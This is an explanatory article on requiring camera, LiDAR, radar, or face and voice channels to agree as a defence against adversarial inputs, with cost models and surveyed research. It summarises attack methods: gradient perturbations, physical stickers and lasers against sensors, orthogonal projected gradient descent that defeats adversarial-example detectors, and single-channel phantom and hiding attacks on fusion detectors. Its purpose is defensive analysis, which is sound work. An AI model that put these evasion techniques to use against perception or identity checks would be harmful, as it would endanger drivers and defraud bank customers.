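# Requiring Several Input Channels to Agree as a Defence Against Adversarial Inputs, and What It Costs Each Side

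## Adversarial inputs, channels and ways of combining them

Requiring several input channels to agree is a defence for automated systems that somebody may try to deceive. A channel is one stream of input, such as the picture from a camera or the sound from a microphone. If a system relies on only one channel, an attacker who can forge that channel controls the decision. If the system accepts a claim only when several channels support it, the attacker may have to forge all of them at once and make them consistent. For the defender, the extra channels require more equipment and engineering work, delay decisions, and cause false alarms when they disagree for innocent reasons.

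Two examples recur below. One is a car that looks for obstacles with a camera, a LiDAR (a laser range scanner) and a radar. The other is a service, such as a bank's, that checks a caller's face and voice on a video call before giving them access to an account. Both combine different modalities, meaning kinds of input that are produced or measured differently. Two cameras on the same car would be two channels but only one modality.

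### What an adversarial input is

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has made or altered so that a system decides wrongly. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice. GoogLeNet, a neural network that labels images, then changed its answer to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) records.

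The attacker finds such a pattern by solving an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\eta}\; J(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The image, written as a list of numbers, is x, the attacker's change to it is η, the correct label is y, and the network's parameters are θ. The loss, J, is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The condition on the right means that no number in the image may change by more than ε. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

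Goodfellow and colleagues solved this approximately in one step, with η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ). They moved each number in the image by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In the GoogLeNet example, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can represent.

One explanation for why such a small change matters is that its effects add up across the inputs. A unit in the network sums n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn. For an image of 150,000 numbers and ε = 0.007, the shift is about 1,050 times the average weight size, although no individual number has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because the increases and decreases it causes in the sum mostly cancel.

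The network's own confidence does little to reveal these errors. Using images of handwritten digits and a much larger ε of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues found that one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A network of the same kind that was also trained on altered images misclassified 17.9% of such images, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%.

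Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have held up. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, reports that stronger attacks keep defeating published defences, including 13 in one study, and that adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary data. These problems are a good reason to look for a check outside the channel under attack.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can touch

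In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data, and can compute the gradient in the formula above directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. NIST classes an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it, as white-box.

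Black-box conditions give only limited protection. According to NIST, recent methods can get past a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, compute an adversarial input on it, and use that input against the real target. Secrecy may not last either, since an attacker can, for example, buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer its software.

It also matters where the attacker intervenes. An attacker who can alter a data file can set every number in it exactly, whereas one working in the physical world has to put an object, a light or a sound in front of a sensor, and the deception must survive changes of distance, viewing angle and lighting. Researchers have done this with printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and with black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs. *Physical Countermeasures*, an entry in an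 attack catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE, also includes disguises, decoys, and laser pointers and light bulbs aimed at the sensor itself.

Fraudsters often use cruder adversarial inputs, which can be made without computing a gradient. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

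The distinction between attacks on digital files and attacks in the physical world is also not always clear. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the full catalogue, includes a case in which two people in China got past the face recognition of Shanghai's tax office by hijacking the camera, and collected $77 million through fake invoices. An attacker who controls the camera can manipulate the data directly, even where the designers expected a live face.

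### Camera, LiDAR and radar

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes what each of the car's sensors measures.

A camera records incoming light as a flat image. It is cheap and captures rich detail such as colour and lettering, but it performs poorly in low light, and a single image contains no direct measurement of distance.

A LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections. It measures distance and shape precisely but captures little of an object's colour or surface pattern.

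A radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure the distance, direction and speed of objects. It keeps working in fog and rain, but it captures much less detail than a camera or LiDAR.

The defence relies on physical differences between sensors. A sticker changes an object's colours but not its shape, so it can fool a camera. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that it barely affects the LiDAR's points. Attackers have also fired lasers at a LiDAR to plant false points. When Cao and colleagues wrote, this method had not been shown to work against camera-based recognition, although they add that lasers do affect camera images. A trick that works on one sensor may therefore fail on another, but it could also work on both.

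Both of these are single-channel attacks, which alter one channel and leave the others accurate. A joint attack alters several channels so that they support the same falsehood.

### Three places to combine channels

Fusion is the combining of channels into one decision. Designers can do it at an early, an intermediate or a late stage. For a camera and a LiDAR the three arrangements look like this:

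```
EARLY          image + points  ->  one network  ->  decision

INTERMEDIATE   image   ->  features  \
                                      joined  ->  network  ->  decision
               points  ->  features  /

LATE           image   ->  network A  ->  decision A  \


rule  ->  decision
               points  ->  network B  ->  decision B  /
```

Early fusion joins the raw data, for instance by projecting the LiDAR's points onto the camera image. A single network can then learn relations between the two, but this requires heavy computation and precise calibration of the sensors' positions. Intermediate fusion joins features, the condensed descriptions of the data that a network computes before producing its output. Late fusion processes each channel separately to produce a decision, then combines the decisions.

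Authors draw these lines in different places. In *Trustworthy and Robust Machine Learning for Multimedia*, Nakano, Zuzak and colleagues define late fusion as combining separate decisions. But in their own late-fusion model, which recognises digits from a written image and a spoken recording, they removed the last layer of each network and fed the joined outputs into a new learned layer. Neither channel produces its own digit prediction, so a model labelled "late fusion" doesn't necessarily provide separate decisions to compare.

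A system with several input channels first has to establish that they concern the same thing. Khan and colleagues describe the usual test in a car. The system projects the LiDAR's box around an object into the camera image, then divides the area that this box and the camera's own box share by the total area they cover. If the result exceeds a threshold, the boxes match. Two boxes of 100 units each that share 60 units score 60/140, or about 0.43, which counts as a match at a threshold of 0.4 but as two different objects at 0.5.

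Matching doesn't settle the main question, which is what to do when the sensors disagree. If the LiDAR produces a box where the camera detects nothing, someone has to decide whether the system keeps the box or drops it.

### Agreement rules

An agreement rule settles that decision. It is the stated condition on which a system accepts a claim, and there are three basic forms:

- **All**: every channel must confirm the claim.
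- **Any**: one confirming channel is enough.
- **k of n**: at least k of the n channels must confirm it, for example two of the car's three sensors.

The first two are the extreme cases of k of n, with k equal to n and to 1.

A rule for combining channels needs to specify the claim it applies to. If the car accepts "there is an obstacle ahead" only when all three sensors report one, it will treat the road as clear when any one sensor reports nothing. The same design is therefore an "all" rule for the obstacle and an "any" rule for the clear road, so how hard it is to beat depends on whether the attacker wants to fake an obstacle or hide one.

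Many systems with several channels do not require the channels to agree. They combine their inputs into one score, so no single channel has to pass. In the caller example, suppose the attacker's fake face scores 0.95, the imitated voice scores 0.40, and the threshold is 0.60. A service that requires both channels to pass rejects the caller. A service that averages the scores gets 0.675 and lets the caller in. A service that accepts either face or voice also lets the caller in, and would do so without any voice imitation.

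All three services could accurately advertise "face and voice recognition", but only the one that requires both to match forces an attacker to forge both. How much harder this makes the attack depends on how strongly success at one forgery correlates with success at the other. Blending the two channels can reduce a forgery's effect, but it can also let one strong forgery determine the result. Nakano and colleagues report fused networks that were only as robust as their easiest-to-attack modality.

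Early and intermediate fusion always blend the channels. A network may learn in training to discount a channel that conflicts with the others, but no explicit rule requires it to, and the behaviour is hard to check. Late fusion can follow any of the three patterns. Cao and colleagues note that hand-written fusion rules are easier for engineers to inspect and debug and can include explicit safety measures, while learned fusion that joins the channels at a deeper level may be more accurate.

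### What makes channels orthogonal

Even a strict "all" rule adds little protection if the same trick fools every channel. Channels are orthogonal when their weaknesses have little in common, so that work on fooling one helps little in fooling another. Channels can be more or less orthogonal, depending on several factors.

The most obvious way to make channels hard to fool together is to use sensors that rely on different physics, as with the sticker that a LiDAR hardly registers. Separate processing and different training data also help, since two channels that pass through the same network can share its blind spots, but they are weak defences on their own. Goodfellow and colleagues report that one adversarial image often fools networks with different architectures and training data, and that averaging several models does not significantly reduce vulnerability. Two networks given the same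 image are therefore far from independent. MITRE recommends ensembles of models that differ enough in architecture, training procedure, features or model family, but these results suggest that ensembles offer limited protection when every model reads the same sensor.

The last condition is that the channels share no component. The car's three sensors may depend on the same clock, calibration file or computer, and an attacker who gains access to that component doesn't need to fool each sensor separately. The problem is worse for the caller service. A face and a voice are quite different signals, but both reach the bank through the caller's device, which in an attack belongs to the attacker.

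### The engineering origin and the assumption underneath

Requiring several channels to agree is an older idea than machine learning. Aircraft controls and industrial safety systems have long used several copies of a critical part and acted on the majority reading, so that one faulty part cannot determine the outcome. Identical copies work reasonably well against random faults, because two copies seldom fail in the same way at the same time. But an attacker looks for a flaw that the copies share, so the number of channels matters less against an attacker than how different they are.

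Current security guidance includes this idea. MITRE's catalogue long listed a mitigation called "Use Multi-Modal Sensors", and PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes the catalogue, still showed that name in a copy from May 2026. In its revision of 31 July 2026, MITRE renamed the entry "Predictive AI Multi-Sensor Fusion". MITRE now calls for "independent physical sensors", ideally of several modalities or "from several perspectives", and lists cameras, infrared, depth sensors, radar, LiDAR and microphones as candidates. It also tells developers to corroborate observations across sensors, so that manipulating one source does not "overly influence" the model's predictions.

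That falls short of requiring the channels to agree. A blend that reduces the weight of each sensor could satisfy it, and perhaps two cameras at different angles could too. NIST is more cautious about the benefit. It cites papers in which multimodal models showed some resilience and others in which attacks on all modalities at once succeeded, and it calls testing such models an open challenge.

Defences that combine channels assume that an attacker does not, or cannot, reach every source at once. Cao and colleagues spell out this assumption in order to challenge it. They reason that if it holds, some fusion algorithm always exists that could rely on the untouched source to detect or prevent the attack. But the algorithm a manufacturer has installed may not do this. Any algorithm also has to identify the untouched source, and when a caller's face passes and the voice fails, the conflict alone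 shows only that something is wrong.

Whether the assumption holds depends on what the attacker can manipulate in each case. An attacker who used stickers against the camera and lasers against the LiDAR would have to carry out both attacks and time them precisely, which is the kind of burden the defence is meant to impose. But a physical object's shape affects both the camera image and the LiDAR's points, so one object might fool both sensors.

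## How an agreement rule changes the attacker's task

An attacker who faces an agreement rule has to choose which channels to forge and then keep the forgeries consistent with each other. A simple model of the effort this takes helps show when a rule makes an attack much harder and when it makes almost no difference.

### A model of the attacker's cost

Suppose that one attempt at forging channel i costs the attacker cᵢ and succeeds with probability pᵢ. The cost covers everything the attacker spends or puts at risk, such as equipment, working time and the chance of arrest, all converted into money. The attacker picks the set of channels S that satisfies the rule most cheaply, and pays an extra amount e_S to make the forgeries match. There may also be development work D, which the attacker does once and can then reuse. Over N successful attacks, the average cost of a success is

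$$\frac{D}{N} \;+\; \frac{e_S + \sum_{i \in S} c_i}{P_S}$$

where P_S is the probability that a single attempt on the set S satisfies the rule. The attacker needs 1/P_S attempts per success on average, so halving that probability hurts the attacker as much as doubling the price of each attempt.

The forgeries have to match in place, time and content. A false obstacle must appear to the camera and the LiDAR in the same spot, or the car will treat it as two objects. It must also appear to both at the same moment and stay aligned as the car approaches. The contents conflict if the camera picture shows a parked lorry while the radar echo comes from something moving at 60 km/h. On a video call, the lips have to move with the words. But real sensors never agree exactly, so designers have to tolerate small differences, and a forgery only has to fall within that tolerance.

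The formula assumes the attacker can retry with the same odds every time, but an attack costs more against a bank that locks an account after three failures. It also adds up the channel costs as if the attacker paid for each one separately, which overstates the total for an attacker who can deceive two sensors with one physical object.

### Three sensors, with invented numbers

A phantom attack makes a system perceive something that is absent. In this example, the attacker wants a car to brake for an obstacle that isn't there. One attempt deceives the camera with probability 0.5, the LiDAR with probability 0.3 and the radar with probability 0.2 (all invented figures).

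If the three successes are independent, so that the result on one sensor gives no information about the others, the probabilities multiply. A car that brakes only when all three sensors report an obstacle will brake for the phantom in 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3% of attempts. If two reports out of three are enough, the attacker can succeed in four ways: with the camera and LiDAR only, the camera and radar only, the LiDAR and radar only, or all three. The total is

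$$0.12 + 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.25$$

or 25%. If any single report is enough, the figure is 72%.

To turn these into costs, suppose an attempt costs $100 on the camera, $200 on the LiDAR and $300 on the radar, and that matching the forgeries costs $100 for two sensors and $200 for three. Leaving development work aside for now, the attacker's options are:

| Rule for accepting an obstacle | Sensors attacked | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Average cost per success |
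|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | Camera | $100 | 50% | $200 |
| Two of three | Camera and LiDAR | $400 | 15% | $2,667 |
| Two of three | All three | $800 | 25% | $3,200 |
| All three | All three | $800 | 3% | $26,667 |

Under the two-of-three rule, attacking all three sensors succeeds more often, but leaving out the radar costs the attacker less per success. A success costs about 133 times as much under the strictest rule as under the loosest. Each attempt costs eight times as much, and the fall in the chance of success from 50% to 3% multiplies the cost by about another 17. That fall depends on the assumption of independence.

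### Why dependence matters so much

Without that assumption, the probability of deceiving all three sensors is

$$P(\text{camera}) \times P(\text{LiDAR} \mid \text{camera}) \times P(\text{radar} \mid \text{camera and LiDAR})$$

where the bar means "given that the attack has already worked on". Under independence the last two terms are simply 0.3 and 0.2. At the opposite extreme, every attempt that deceives the radar also deceives the LiDAR, and every attempt that deceives the LiDAR also deceives the camera. The terms are then 0.5, 0.6 and 0.67, and their product is 20%. The average cost of a success falls from $26,667 to $4,000, although each sensor is exactly as hard to deceive as before.

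The individual probabilities alone give only bounds on the joint one:

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all } n) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

An attacker can never beat an "all" rule more often than they can beat its strongest channel, which is a real guarantee but a weak one. Here are the results for each number of sensors that the attacker must deceive:

| Sensors the attacker must deceive | Independent | Fully dependent | Possible range |
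|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3% | 20% | 0–20% |
| At least two | 25% | 30% | 0–50% |
| At least one | 72% | 50% | 50–100% |

In the middle row, the defender can do worse than under full dependence. If every attempt that fools the camera also fools exactly one of the other two sensors, the attacker beats a two-of-three rule half the time.

A defender who tests each sensor separately learns the three probabilities but not how often the attacker deceives all three sensors at once. Adding more sensors may therefore achieve very little. A fourth sensor that the attacker deceives half the time would cut the 3% to 1.5% if it were independent of the others, but would leave the 20% unchanged under full dependence.

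The attacker also has some control over how often the sensors are deceived together. Suppose a different trick deceives each sensor in only 15% of attempts, but whenever it deceives one, it deceives all three. It is less effective than the original, independent attack against each individual sensor, but it beats the "all" rule five times as often.

Work on ordinary faults gives reasons to expect some overlap in how sensors fail. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), fusion algorithms often rely implicitly on the camera, LiDAR and radar degrading independently. This assumption holds reasonably well when, for instance, sunlight blinds the camera but the radar still measures distance. It can fail when software delays or freezes the data before fusion, or when a calibration error shifts the sensors' positions relative to each other while each sensor still appears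 healthy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging a set of sensors by the failure conditions it covers rather than by its size. For defence against attackers, it makes sense to judge the set by the attack methods it covers.

### The rule protects in one direction only

A hiding attack makes a system miss something that is present. If all three sensors must confirm an obstacle before the car brakes, the attacker can hide a real obstacle by deceiving any one of them. If the same invented probabilities are now the chances of hiding the obstacle from each sensor, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attack on all three sensors succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 3% for phantom attacks under the same rule.

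The attacker doesn't even need to try all three sensors. Attacking the camera alone costs $100 and works half the time, so a success costs $200 on average, the same as against a car with only a camera. The attacker doesn't have to forge matching LiDAR or radar readings, because accurate readings from those sensors don't affect the result. Against a car that relied on radar alone, the attacker would succeed only 20% of the time, so under this rule adding the camera and LiDAR makes the car easier to attack.

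Letting any single sensor confirm an obstacle reverses the figures. To hide an obstacle, the attacker now has to fool all three sensors and succeeds 3% of the time, while a phantom attack succeeds 72% of the time.

If k of n channels must confirm a claim, an attacker needs to deceive k channels to fake it and n − k + 1 to suppress it. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising one by a channel lowers the other by a channel. They are equal only when n is odd and k is a bare majority, so no rule for two sensors makes both attacks equally hard. With three sensors, a two-of-three rule allows both attacks in 25% of cases, assuming independence.

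Dependence between the sensors raises the attacker's chance of deceiving all three from 3% to 20%, but lowers the chance of deceiving at least one from 72% to 50%, because the successes fall on the same attempts more often. Making the channels as different as possible is therefore the best defence against an attacker who must deceive all of them, but it gives more separate chances to an attacker who needs to deceive only one.

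The caller service has the same asymmetry. Requiring both face and voice to match makes impersonation harder, but someone who wants to lock out the real customer only has to disrupt one, for example by playing noise into the call. An innocent error in either check can also lock the customer out.

### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

Software engineers relied on the independence assumption long before anyone applied it to adversarial inputs. In N-version programming, several teams work separately to write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, a given pair of versions fails together on one input in a million.

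The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to write programs for a simplified anti-missile system that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same shared faults every time.

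This produced 27 versions, nine from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California at Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

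The 27 versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected under independence at 127. At least three versions failed on 704 of those inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, fewer than one such input would be expected in the whole million. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

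The shared mistakes came from the problem the programmers were solving. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, but with limited precision the two comparisons can give different results in borderline cases. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis all the common faults occurred at both universities. Knight and Leveson also mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system, so shared failures also occur outside software.

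Knight and Leveson had tested one fairly small problem with student programmers, and they wrote that N-version programming might still work, only less well than the theory predicts. Some of the method's proponents criticised the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

A recent replication supports both the result and the caution. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding tools from several companies and had them implement it in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Of a million random inputs, 429 caused two or more of these versions to fail together, against about 115 expected. Many versions made the same geometrical error, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the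 smallest circle that contains them. Voting nevertheless reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times.

So redundancy can be worth having even when failures are correlated. But these results, including the 419 failures in a million, are for random inputs. An attacker who knew about the shared error could submit only inputs that trigger it, and the majority would then be wrong every time.

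The programs in the experiments also all received the same data, whereas a camera and a radar receive different data. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports preliminary evidence that the errors of neural networks may be correlated even when the networks use different sources of data, but adds that the findings do not directly apply to sensors as physically different as camera, LiDAR and radar. It is reasonable to expect the errors of those sensors to overlap less than the errors of 27 Pascal programs, but the overlap needs to be measured.

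More accurate components don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. In one comparison, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

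Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need, experiments cannot justify the assumption that software versions fail independently. If two versions each fail once in a million inputs, independence predicts one joint failure in a trillion, and nobody can run enough trials to check that.

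### Why a second constraint may not slow the search

So far, each of the attacker's attempts has had fixed odds of success. An attacker who can compute gradients can search more effectively, adjusting the input step by step until it meets every condition at once. Research on detectors suggests that adding a condition often does not make this search much harder.

A detector is a second check that rejects inputs that seem adversarial. The attacker then needs an image that the classifier labels wrongly and the detector accepts. Earlier attackers usually optimised a weighted sum of these two goals. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains why this often failed. Nobody knows the right weighting in advance, and it may change during the search. The attacker can easily end up with an image that passes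 the detector by a wide margin but that the classifier still labels correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call this "perturbation waste", because the attacker has used the permitted change on a goal already achieved.

They propose two remedies. Their selective method works only on whichever goal remains unmet. Their orthogonal method also removes from each step the part that would disturb the other goal. (Here "orthogonal" has its geometrical meaning, at right angles, and doesn't refer to channels with different weaknesses.)

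This can work because an image made of 150,000 numbers can change in 150,000 independent directions, and keeping the detector's score steady rules out, to a first approximation, only one of them. This second constraint becomes a serious obstacle if the two goals require changes in almost exactly opposite directions, because removing the conflicting part of the step then leaves very little of it. Otherwise the attacker usually has plenty of directions to choose from. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes ways to find several attack directions at right angles to each other from a single starting image.

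Bryniarski and colleagues tested the methods on four published, previously unbroken detectors. Each attack had to produce a specific wrong label, chosen at random beforehand, which is harder than producing any wrong label. The table shows the results of the better method against each detector when each pixel value could change by at most 1% of its full range. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine images that the detector rejects.

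| Detector | Earlier success rate | New attack, 5% false alarms | New attack, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot (traps planted in the classifier) | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis (the classifier's internal activity) | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency (disagreement between two networks) | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Steganalysis (statistics of neighbouring pixels) | 3% | 99% | 54% |

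When Bryniarski and colleagues allowed changes of about 3%, all four attacks succeeded every time at the 5% false-alarm rate. Raising the false-alarm rate to 50% stopped some attacks, but a detector that rejects half of all genuine images is hardly usable.

The Sensitivity Inconsistency detector is the closest of the four to an agreement rule, because it compares the answers of two networks and flags an image when they differ too much. But both networks receive the same image, so the detector checks a single input channel twice. The attackers also had full knowledge of the classifier and the detector, and for the steganalysis test Bryniarski and colleagues built their own version of the detector.

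An attacker who can write data directly into every channel can treat the image and the LiDAR points as one longer list of numbers, and agreement between them as one more condition in the search for an adversarial input. An attacker who has to work through physical objects and signals has far fewer settings to adjust, and can't rely on having as many ways to change the input.

### How many inputs the attacker controls

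A new channel adds a condition the attacker must meet, but it also adds inputs that help an attacker who can reach them. Byler, Bishoff and colleagues (2024) warn in *Gumby*, a report from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, that additional inputs can improve a model's predictions while they "expand the threat space for adversarial attacks".

Several of the same researchers worked out how the number of inputs matters. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, let the attacker change only d of a network's n input numbers. They found that success depends almost entirely on a single quantity:

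$$\epsilon \left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^{1/q}$$

Here ε is the limit on the change, as before, and q is 1 if that limit applies to each number separately, or 2 if it applies to the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. When q is 1, an attacker who controls a tenth of the inputs therefore needs ten times the permitted change to do as well as one who controls all of them. When q is 2, the attacker needs about 3.2 times the permitted change.

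The reason is that the small effects described earlier add up across the numbers the attacker changes. If the attacker changes only d of the n numbers, a unit's weighted sum shifts by about εmd instead of εmn, where m is again the average size of a weight.

Godfrey and colleagues checked the pattern on three image classifiers of increasing size, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs for the largest. The attacker's success fell sharply only when they controlled less than about 10% of the inputs.

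Suppose a network that blends its channels takes 150,000 numbers from a camera and 50,000 from a LiDAR. An attacker who can reach only the camera still controls 75% of the inputs and, by the formula, needs a change only a third larger than if they controled both channels. An attacker who could alter only 2,000 of the 200,000 numbers would need a change 100 times as large. These are rough extrapolations, because Godfrey and colleagues chose the inputs at random within single images, and the LiDAR's numbers may influence the decision much more or less than the same quantity of numbers from the camera.

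An explicit agreement rule avoids part of this problem. If the rule requires confirmation from a separate network that reads only the LiDAR, an attacker who can reach only the camera cannot fake that confirmation by changing the image. An attacker who can reach both can adjust 50,000 more numbers but must also meet one more condition. Whether a channel helps the defender therefore depends mainly on whether the attacker can reach it.

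### Development cost and cost per attack

The detector study also shows how D differs from the other costs in the model. Bryniarski and colleagues had to devise a method and, for the steganalysis detector, rewrite a calculation so that they could compute gradients through it. They published their code and describe the method as a change of a few lines to a standard attack, so the next attacker with the same access to the models can skip most of that development. Running the attack took minutes on one graphics processor for small images and a few hours for larger ones.

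Each attempt at a physical attack may still require someone to place an object, aim a device or stand near the road, with some risk of getting caught. Good software improves the forgery but doesn't remove this work or risk.

Suppose, in the invented car example, that learning to forge all three channels consistently costs $100,000. With independent successes and an "all" rule, an attacker who wants a single success pays about $126,700 on average, most of it for development. An attacker who wants a thousand successes pays an average of about $26,800 for each, because development adds only $100 per success. If the successes are fully dependent, the average for a thousand falls to $4,100 each.

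A defence that raises only the cost of developing an attack can discourage someone planning a single attack, but it does little against a fraud ring that calls banks every day or a trick that works on every car of the same model. Changing the system regularly may force such attackers to repeat some of the development. Otherwise the defender has to make each attempt more expensive or less likely to succeed, and how well that deters attackers depends on how much they stand to gain.

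## Why attacking one channel is often enough

The cost model above assumes a written rule that fixes how many channels must confirm a claim. The leading camera-LiDAR detectors instead combine the sensors' features inside one network, and training determines how much each feature counts. Researchers have repeatedly fooled such networks by attacking only one sensor, so an attacker doesn't have to make several forgeries match.

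### How a false channel outweighs a true one

Training lowers a fusion network's average error on recordings in which the channels nearly always represent the same scene correctly. These recordings contain hardly any images that conflict with the LiDAR points, so training does not teach the network to require agreement, or to respond in any particular way when the two conflict.

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, use a very small network to explain how an attacker can exploit this. It has two camera features, a₁ and a₂, and three LiDAR features, b₁ to b₃. The fusion step adds them up with different weights to produce new features:

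$$c_i = w_{i1}a_1 + w_{i2}a_2 + w_{i3}b_1 + w_{i4}b_2 + w_{i5}b_3$$

If an attacker changes a₁ by Δ, each fused feature changes by w_{i1}Δ. The LiDAR features are as accurate as before, but the later layers receive only the fused features, so the error can spread to the final decision. The damage depends on the weight given to a₁, the largest Δ the attacker can produce, and the network's design. For example, if the network passed only a₂ to the fusion step, changing a₁ would have no effect.

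Giving the more accurate sensor a large weight may not protect a detector from an attack on the other sensor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector computes 0.3 × camera + 0.7 × LiDAR and reports an obstacle if the result exceeds 0.5. Each sensor's feature is normally 1 when there is an obstacle and 0 when there isn't. If the camera breaks and its feature drops to 0, a real obstacle still scores 0.7 and the detector reports it. But the camera's feature is the output of a network, and an adversarial image may push it well outside its normal range, say to −2. The score is then 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 = 0.1, and the detector misses the obstacle.

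Tests in which a sensor fails or goes dark reveal little about how a system will cope with an attack, because an attacked camera can supply strong evidence for the wrong answer rather than just no evidence.

Limiting the camera's feature to the range from 0 to 1 would fix this problem, because the camera alone could then neither hide an obstacle nor fake one. But the LiDAR's weight of 0.7 exceeds the threshold by itself, so the LiDAR alone could do both and would in practice determine the detector's output.

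### Colour and thermal images

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) measured how much damage one false channel can do in *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*. They attacked MFNet, a network that takes a colour image and a thermal image of a street and labels each pixel by what it shows, such as a car or a person. Their dataset contained 1,569 pairs of images, about half taken at night.

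The attackers knew the whole network. They used the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats it in many smaller steps. The network's score is the overlap between its labelled regions and the correct ones, again measured as shared area divided by total area. The table shows how much of the normal score remained after the PGD attack, for three limits on the change to each value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

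| Image attacked | Limit 10 | Limit 20 | Limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 53% | 37% | 29% |
| Thermal only | 55% | 41% | 33% |
| Both | 35% | 28% | 27% |

At the middle limit, attacking the colour image alone removed 63% of the score, and also attacking the thermal image removed only nine percentage points more. With the one-step method, attacks on a single image left 34% to 55% of the score.

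Yu and colleagues show that one false channel is enough to do serious damage. They conclude that the network was as vulnerable as one with a single input, but they give no results for a colour-only or thermal-only network under the same attacks, so we can't tell whether the damage would have been worse without the second channel.

### Reliance on a preferred sensor

Fusion networks often depend much more on one sensor than on the others. Cheng and colleagues list the published mean average precision of several camera-LiDAR detectors. This score runs from 0 to 1, rising when a detector finds real objects and falling when it reports false ones. One detector, BEVFusion-PKU, scores 0.227 with only the camera, 0.649 with only the LiDAR and 0.679 with both, so adding the camera to the LiDAR raises the score by only 0.03.

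Such a system is fragile if its preferred sensor has problems. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, found that most fusion methods developed on ordinary data fail when something disrupts the LiDAR input. They tested noisy data rather than deliberate attacks.

In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested whether an attacker has to target the LiDAR or whether the camera matters too, using AVOD, an open-source camera-LiDAR detector. They first paired every image from 600 recorded scenes with the LiDAR data from every scene, giving 360,000 combinations, nearly all of them mismatched. The detector still drew 91% of the boxes correctly according to the LiDAR. It largely ignored the images when they showed a different street.

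Park and colleagues then attacked the detector through the image alone. Using 3,000 scenes, they made it miss 94% of the vehicles and 97% of the pedestrians and cyclists it had previously detected. Phantom attacks, which added objects that weren't there, succeeded 89% of the time for vehicles and 91% for pedestrians and cyclists.

These two results are compatible because the mismatched images in the first test were ordinary photographs of other streets, with no pattern designed to lower the detector's score for a particular car. An attacker searches for such a pattern. A mismatch test can therefore show which sensor a network relies on more under ordinary conditions, but not which sensor an attacker could exploit.

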